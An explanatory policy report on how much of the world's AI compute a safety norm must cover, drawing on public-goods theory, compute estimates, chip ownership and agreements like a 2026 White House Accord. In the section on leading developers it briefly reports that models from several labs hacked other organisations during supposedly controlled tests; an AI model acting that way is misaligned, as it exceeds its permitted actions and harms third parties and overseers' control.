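# How Much of the World's AI Compute Must Follow a Safety Norm for It to Protect Anyone

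## What it means for enough compute to be covered

AI safety norms are rules that AI developers, or the governments that regulate them, adopt to make dangerous outcomes less likely. They appear in company policies, laws and draft treaties, and each norm protects only as far as people follow it. Suppose developers holding nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power agree to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, while the holders of the remaining tenth go on as before. The tested models are presumably safer, but testing them does not protect people from the untested ones.

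A tenth is also a large amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from a research institute that measures the AI industry, estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. A tenth of that is two million, more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had for all its work at that date. The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's supply. How much of the total a norm has to reach before it makes people safer depends on the norm, the harm, and how the efforts of separate developers combine.

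### Compute and coverage

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a task, such as training a model, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Chips differ in speed, so compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents rather than in chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure relies on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can differ from them.

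Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on a very large set of examples. This keeps many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute for each answer, but the total across all answers is large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving its users and doing research and training. Once a model is trained, its parameters can be stored in a file, and anyone who obtains that file can run the model without repeating the training. A norm that covers every large training run can therefore still leave a great deal of use uncovered.

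Coverage is the share of compute, talent or deployment whose holders follow a given norm. A company that signs an agreement and then cheats counts as uncovered. Even among honest companies, coverage depends on whether the AI developer or the chip owner adopts the norm, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies. If Anthropic adopts a rule, the rule governs its work on chips owned by Amazon and Google, but not the work of their other tenants. If Amazon imposed the same rule on everyone who rents from it, coverage would be quite different, even though the chips would be the same.

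### Kinds of norm and kinds of harm

Safety norms differ in what they require. Under a testing rule, a developer must measure what a new model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it to the public. Misuse safeguards are the refusals, filters and account bans that stop customers from using a model to do harm. Security rules are meant to prevent criminals or foreign governments from stealing a model's weights (its parameters). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, the most advanced at the time, without necessarily stopping it.

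The harms differ mainly in who can cause them. A developer's own accident, such as a faulty system that wipes a client's records, mostly affects that developer's clients. Customers may misuse a model that a developer hosts, but the developer can at least watch for abuse and close accounts. Loss of control means that a system pursues something its operators did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. If the system is capable enough, the damage will spread beyond them. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so people can misuse it on their own machines without going through any company.

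Coverage matters much more for some of these combinations than for others. Testing at one company reduces accidents among that company's clients even if no rival tests anything. Securing weights achieves little when an equally capable model is free to download. A leading developer that slows down alone gains time only until the next one catches up, and may simply lose its lead.

### How separate efforts add up

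Economists have a general treatment of this problem in the theory of public goods, which are benefits, such as flood defence, that people enjoy whether or not they contribute. The traditional assumption was that the amount of a public good equals the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. If x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ are the efforts of n members of a community, and X is the protection they all receive, the rules are:

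- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ

AI-written fraud comes fairly close to summation. If fraudsters used all models equally and gave up when refused, safeguards on 60% of use would prevent about 60% of the fraud. There would be no threshold, and each additional developer that joined would prevent a share of the fraud roughly equal to its share of use. But many fraudsters would not give up. If they can move to an uncovered model that is nearly as good, 60% coverage prevents much less than 60% of the harm, and in the extreme case almost none.

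That limit is the weakest-link rule, and dangerous open-weight models are its clearest example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Other developers' safeguards, however strict, have no effect on what someone does with a downloaded copy. A norm against releasing such models therefore has to cover everyone able to build one. It can leave out chip owners who have far too little compute to do so.

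The same test contains a case of best shot. GLM 5.3 found a way into Firefox by studying repairs that programmers had written but that had not yet reached users. One competent team can find a flaw and write a repair that serves everybody, so the coverage needed may be as low as a single developer. Installing the repair is summation again, because each user who installs it protects one more machine, so this stage of the defence can need millions of ordinary users.

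Hirshleifer was interested in how much people would contribute voluntarily. The shortfall that economists expect in contributions to public goods is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. When the smallest effort decides the outcome, a member who does less than the others lowers the protection for everyone, including that member, and cannot count on others to make up the difference. When only the largest effort counts, almost everyone can leave the work to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for them.

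The most worrying cases in AI look like weakest links, so this result might be encouraging, but it assumes that every member wants the protection. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, or that expects to gain more from skipping the tests than it stands to lose, has no such reason to do its part.

Many real cases fall between the pure rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot games as extremes, with "weaker link" and "better shot" situations between them. Theft of model weights is probably a weaker-link case. If three companies hold models of similar ability, a thief will prefer the one with the poorest security. Better security at the other two still helps, because the thief may not know which company is the weakest or may have a contact only at one of the others.

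Coverage can also have a tipping point, a level beyond which adoption sustains itself because each developer's willingness to follow the norm depends on how many others already do. Pacing is a likely example, since few companies want to slow down while their rivals speed ahead. Suppose there are ten developers of equal size. Two will slow down whatever the others do, and the other eight will do so only if at least four others have. Without intervention, only two slow down. If a government persuades two more to join them, adoption reaches the 40% threshold and the remaining six follow. The two that needed persuading then have enough reason to stay, because more than four others have also slowed down.

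Hirshleifer's rules give the protection that results from a given set of efforts, whereas a tipping point concerns how those efforts come about. If one of the ten in the example would never slow down, adoption would still tip at 40% but would stop at nine, and for a weakest-link harm, nine out of ten may be no better than two.

### From a percentage to an amount

For harms that depend on someone training a dangerous model, the useful figure is the largest training run that the uncovered compute would allow:

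**largest run (FLOP) = uncovered share × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A training time of 100 days is in line with experience. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

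Suppose a norm covers 99% of the world's compute, leaving outsiders with 200,000 of 20 million H100-equivalents. These can perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second at peak, or 8 × 10¹⁹ at 40% utilisation. At that utilisation, the largest training run outsiders could complete in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is more than the largest known training run, that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI.

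The largest training run to date probably used more compute than the largest known one, so the 1% slice may no longer match it. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies rarely publish their training compute, that outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate.

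The other inputs are uncertain too. Some of the chips that manufacturers have sold are not running yet. Epoch AI thinks 16 million were probably in operation at the end of 2025, and using that number lowers the result to about 5.5 × 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the peak speed. A developer could also train for longer than 100 days. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs below about nine months, a limit that would allow nearly three times as much computation.

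The formula's most generous assumption is that all the uncovered chips work together on one run. Two hundred thousand chips scattered among thousands of owners, most of whom are using them for something else, are much less of a threat than the same number in one place. But a single site can hold far more than the 1% slice. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, more than five times as many. If one site of that size stayed outside a norm, nobody would need to gather scattered chips to do such a run.

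People who draft treaties already tend to think in amounts of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips needed to exceed each ceiling in 100 days, under the same assumptions as before.

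| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (lowest proposed ceiling) | about 290 | 0.0014% |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | about 145,000 | 0.7% |
| 10²⁷ (highest proposed ceiling) | about 290,000 | 1.4% |

Coverage of 99.9% would be more than enough for the highest proposed ceiling on training runs but far too little for the lowest, because the remaining 20,000 H100-equivalents could carry out a run about seventy times larger than the lowest ceiling allows. The coverage needed also depends on the world's stock of chips, which roughly tripled in 2025. If the stock tripled again, the same uncovered 1% could carry out a run three times as large.

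The percentage of compute covered is still a fair guide for harms that add up, like the fraud in the earlier example. But when a single training run can cause the harm, the percentage means little unless we compare the absolute amount of uncovered compute with the amount needed to train a dangerous system, which falls as methods improve.

People give four main answers to how much coverage is enough. Some think it is enough to cover a few leading developers, because only they can build the most dangerous systems of the day. Others think it is enough to cover the countries that control the supply of advanced chips, because those countries could hold back everyone else by deciding who may buy them. A third group thinks a norm must cover almost everyone, because a single developer outside it could cause a catastrophe. A fourth accepts that dangerous systems will spread and thinks a norm needs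 to cover only enough compute to keep defenders ahead of attackers.

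## Who holds the world's AI chips, researchers and users

A safety norm needs fewer adopters to cover most of the world's AI compute when fewer organisations hold that compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Analysts call these five the hyperscalers, after the scale of their data centres. All except Meta are cloud companies.

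Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any of the top hyperscalers. Another 24% or so belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI, and many other owners, some of them unidentified.

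### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Companies rarely say how many chips they own, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered. It uses the designers' revenue, typical chip prices, analysts' reports and statements to investors. For most chips, the top of the estimated range is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia's chips and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

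Epoch AI (2026) next assigns the chips to buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then compares the result with each company's spending on equipment. Chips that a cloud company rents out count as its own, whoever uses them.

In some versions of the headline figure, the five companies own about two-thirds of the world's compute rather than 71%, probably because of a mistake that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April 2026. The original count included some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The five companies' 14.2 million H100-equivalents are 71% of the corrected total of 20 million and 68% of the original 21 million.

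A bigger weakness is that the ownership shares date from the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world's stock at the start of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, also shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. By the end of 2026, the 71% figure will therefore leave out more than half of the compute ever sold. The hyperscalers' share may not have changed much, but nobody can infer that from the 2025 data.

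### Why national shares disagree

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute or chips run from about 5% to 18%, while estimates for the United States mostly fall between 70% and 80%. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

The older figures count large, publicly known clusters by location. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used public information on about 500 systems and found that the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. They excluded any system that, when it started up, had less than 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so one newly discovered system can shift the national shares noticeably. China's share in the data rises to about 40% at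 the start of 2022 and then falls, and the researchers were unsure whether the change was real or came from gaps in their data.

Secrecy makes the Chinese part of such data particularly weak. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The figures come from Epoch AI, which many others who write about compute also use, so agreement between two published shares is often not independent confirmation. Coverage has improved, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites.

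The size of the American lead also depends on the unit of measurement. The American systems that Pilz and colleagues found have less than five times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, but nearly eight times as much in H100-equivalents, which give more weight to chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic. China's share of the same clusters is about 15% by the first measure and closer to 10% by the second.

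More recent national estimates are based on chip shipments. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip together, so customs records reveal a good deal about where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news article about the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the US share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. This share is far higher than China's 10% share of compute because the chips in China are, on average, much slower.

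Counting chips by owner gives China its lowest figure, the 5% given earlier. That count left out smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would raise Chinese companies' share to between 8% and 10%, close to the customs figure. US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and neither method includes those chips in China's share. Chinese developers may therefore use a larger share of the world's compute than any of these figures.

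The relevant share depends on who would enforce the norm. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory no matter who owns the chips, so location is the natural measure for a national law. For an agreement among companies, who owns and who uses the chips matters more.

### Owning chips and using them

Like Anthropic, OpenAI rents almost all its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which build their parent companies' most advanced models, share their parents' chips with other work, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, is unusual in owning most of the chips it uses.

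In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each of these developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column below shows each estimate divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
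| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the compute in operation. This fits Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, which put the share at probably less than half and OpenAI's alone at 10–15%. Both estimates depend on how quickly buyers install their chips. The 16 million figure assumes that chips start running three months after delivery. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the same five developers used 51% of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet include Chinese developers.

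If all five developers adopt a norm on training but the cloud companies do not, about 10 million H100-equivalents remain outside it, based on the 16 million figure. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, roughly seventy times the computation used to train Grok 4. Nobody could devote all of them to one training run, but a customer with enough money needs only a small part of them. A norm that binds only developers gives a cloud company no reason to turn that customer away.

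If the five hyperscalers instead imposed the norm on their tenants and their own divisions, it would cover 71% of the chips sold, including most of those that Anthropic and OpenAI use. It would not cover any chips OpenAI rents from CoreWeave or those in SpaceXAI's own data centres. About 5.8 million H100-equivalents would remain outside the norm, and Chinese companies own just under a fifth of these. Cloud companies can enforce some norms more easily than others. They know who their customers are and how many chips each one rents, but to test a model for dangerous abilities they need access to it, which usually only its developer can give.

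Developers do not control every machine that runs their models, either. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and Epoch AI thinks including this would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not operate the chips. If it promised to monitor customers for misuse, it would need Microsoft's cooperation to do so on Microsoft's service.

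Compute can also move from one developer to another without any chips changing owner. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. That is slightly more than a developer would need to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed treaty ceiling, in 100 days. If Anthropic follows a norm and xAI does not, the rental brings the site under the norm for as long as it lasts.

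The leading developers' share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. A norm that covered only those two companies would then reach most of the world's compute without adding members. This assumes that the difference in growth lasts, which becomes harder as the two companies use up the chips that others now have. More recent spending figures also suggest a rising share, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

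### The companies that make the chips

Governments use the AI chip supply chain as leverage because far fewer companies can make the chips than can buy them. At the first stage, design, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Voronoi, a website for data graphics, reports that in the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD and Amazon a little over 220,000 each, and Huawei 132,000.

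Most designers send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips and has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips of every kind. TSMC is developing plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its production is still in Taiwan. Huawei depends on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed next to the processor so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. TSMC then packages the memory and the processor together. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest patterns onto silicon.

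Memory and packaging limit the supply of AI chips more than processor production does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Most advanced processors go into other products, such as phones. TSMC could have made many more processors for AI, but there was too little memory and packaging to turn them into finished chips. Memory and packaging are also the better guide to how many AI chips exist, because so little of either goes to anything else.

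Huawei is the main supplier outside this chain, although it still relies on parts from it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Its latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's less mature software uses the hardware less efficiently.

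Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip production. Its 2026 production draws on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached similar ratios. Using production figures it considered very generous to Huawei, it estimated Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

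Huawei's output is four per cent of Nvidia's, but on paper one year of it is about three times what a developer would need to exceed the highest training ceiling in the treaty proposals within 100 days. An agreement that covered every chip from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon but left out Huawei would include almost all new compute, yet whoever bought Huawei's chips might still be able to exceed every proposed ceiling.

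### Researchers

The best evidence on where frontier researchers work is indirect. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies had helped develop 338 (71%) of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's records by early 2025, and had trained 18 of the 25 largest. By country, experience with large models looks about as concentrated as compute. The measure is crude because it counts a model built by twenty people the same as one built by a thousand, and because a company's staff may live or have trained in other countries. It also doesn't show how researchers are divided among the American companies, which matters for a norm that only some of those companies adopt.

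Expertise also spreads more easily than hardware. A company that gives up a chip can no longer use it, but a researcher who changes jobs can bring methods to the new employer while former colleagues keep using them. In 2025 Meta offered very large pay packages to attract top researchers. If researchers leave a company with strict safety rules for one without them, they take much of their knowledge with them but no longer have to follow those rules.

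The number of researchers may become less important as AI does more of their work. OpenAI's researchers heavily use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of this use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents take over much of the research, a developer's research capacity will depend more on compute and less on staff, so figures on compute use will become a better guide to that capacity.

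### Users

A few companies also account for much of the world's AI use. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and its position is even stronger in paid use. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. But revenue probably overstates the two American companies' share of the world's use, because people who use free products or run free models add little or nothing to it. Revenue can also change within months. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

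Open-weight models are the hardest part of deployment to measure, since a developer cannot see what happens to a model after someone downloads it. Download counts don't measure use, because one copy may sit unused while another serves thousands of a cloud company's customers. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' clouds all offer open-weight models. A norm for cloud companies could therefore cover some of this use, but not copies on people's own machines.

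Users who switch to an open-weight model to avoid a norm lose little capability. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, GLM 5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A norm could therefore cover most paid use and still do little to stop a determined attacker willing to use slightly older capabilities.

| What is held | Main holders and their share | Date | Main weakness in the data |
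|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by owner | Five hyperscalers 71%; Chinese companies just over 5%, or 8–10% with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Less than half of the compute sold by the end of 2026 |
| Chips, by country | United States 72%; China about 10% | 2022 to 2026 | Does not show who uses the chips |
| Compute, by user | Five developers about 38%, possibly about half | End of 2025 | Uncertain number of chips in operation; no Chinese developers |
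| Chip design | Nvidia over 66% of capacity | Late 2025 | Estimated from revenue and prices |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC about 90% | 2025 | Includes chips for other products |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, most of the supply | 2025 | No precise split between the three |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, all of them | 2026 | Little uncertainty |
| Frontier researchers | American companies helped to develop 71% of notable models | Early 2025 | Counts models instead of people |
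| Paid use | Six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined | October 2026 | Omits free use and other large companies |
| Open-weight use | Anyone with suitable hardware | 2026 | Downloads do not measure use |

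## The view that a few leading developers are enough

Some people think a safety norm needs to cover little more than the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models. A model has to be very capable before it can help design a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, so the first model able to do so will almost certainly come from a leading developer. If that developer tests its models carefully, it can find the danger, hold the model back, warn governments and help prepare defences before others catch up. Most of the world's compute can stay outside the norm, because its owners use it for other work or for weaker models.

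Recent events fit this argument. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during supposedly controlled tests. Meta has disclosed a similar incident. All four are leading developers, although less open companies may have had unreported incidents.

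### The race to the top

The leaders' norm would protect more people if it also changed what other developers do. Amodei says this could happen through a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works. Rivals can copy the safety methods that a company publishes. A company known for a responsible practice also attracts researchers its rivals want, so the rivals adopt the practice to compete for them. Amodei sees a similar effect with customers.

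Amodei describes hiring in the most detail. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in a field where a few employers compete for the same scarce researchers. But researchers can just as easily leave a careful company for a careless one that pays more, and Amodei does not count how many practices have spread and how many have not.

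Embedded evaluators are a recent example of a practice that did spread. They are outside specialists who work inside a company, with much the same access as its staff, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that within days Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of the month, six companies had promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors.

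The practice may have weakened as it spread, since an auditor need not have the desk, badge and laptop that Amodei promised evaluators. Competition for staff was only one cause. The hacking incidents had already led to calls for regulation, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, publicly warning of the threat to humanity.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A leader that slows down to be careful may lose some of that influence, but if it stays ahead by building better models, its rivals have to move faster to keep up, and everyone has less time to prepare. Amodei thinks the approach still works, though less strongly, for a company that is not in the lead. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for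 its mission.

Amodei no longer thinks that setting an example is enough. His September plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first, embedded evaluators, by itself. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he added an outline for legislation. He supports relying on a few leaders to spread good practice, but he wants much wider coverage for pacing.

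### The White House Accord

The clearest test of this view is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which US President Donald Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI) on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed the accord and circulated the draft.

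The text is less than 400 words long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its central part, under which each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
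2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duties. It also contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its last paragraph leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

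At first the accord had no timetable either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

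David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, is among the accord's strongest supporters. In an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said safety is the developers' own responsibility. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he had also told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. If developers can and should act alone, they have no reason to wait for an international agreement.

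International efforts so far give this argument some support. AFP reports that on 21 September, Germany, Canada and at least 18 other countries called for mandatory tests and outside reviews of leading models. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, so the countries that signed can host at most 18% of it. Eight days later, the accord covered far more of the relevant developers, but it asks less of them than mandatory testing would.

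### How much compute the signatories have

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI owned about 0.6 million. Meta's total has to be estimated. The five hyperscalers together owned 14.2 million, which leaves 9.2 million for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If those four owned equal amounts, Meta had 2.3 million, and the accord's signatories owned about 7.9 million, or 40% of the world's 20 million. Meta probably owned at least the 1 million that its main AI laboratory used, and it owned less than Google, so the signatories' share was probably between 33% and 53%.

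The signatories' share of use is easier to estimate, because the five developers in Epoch AI's table all signed. These five used about 38% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, or about half if new chips take longer to install. Use is also the better measure because the accord concerns the companies' own models, not those of their cloud customers. Nvidia's signature also places no duty on the companies that buy its chips.

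Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed to it. No Chinese company signed either. If Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 6.9 million, or roughly a third of the world's total. Microsoft's absence matters most, because it develops its own models, owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud.

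Two earlier agreements covered different groups. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and every developer that later signed the White House Accord except Nvidia, which joined the Seoul agreement afterwards.

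The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The table uses the end-of-2025 compute figures for all three agreements, with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle assumed to have owned equal amounts. The last column counts only the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates and divides their compute by 16 million, so it leaves out the models that Microsoft and Amazon build themselves.

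| Agreement | Large chip owners that signed | Large chip owners that did not | Share of chips owned | Share of compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI | Oracle | About 63% | 38% |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Meta, Oracle | About 51% | 32% |
| White House Accord (2026) | Google, Meta, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | About 40% | 38% |

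The EU code has the smallest share of use but the most legal force. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, which binds every company that offers such models in the EU. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. Meta, which has not signed, must comply too and show it by other means. The Commission can fine companies that break the rules. Counting signatures therefore understates the coverage of the European rules.

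### Signing is not coverage

With voluntary agreements, though, counting signatories usually overstates compliance, because a company can sign and then do little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the previous US administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores used only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose, but outsiders had no way to tell.

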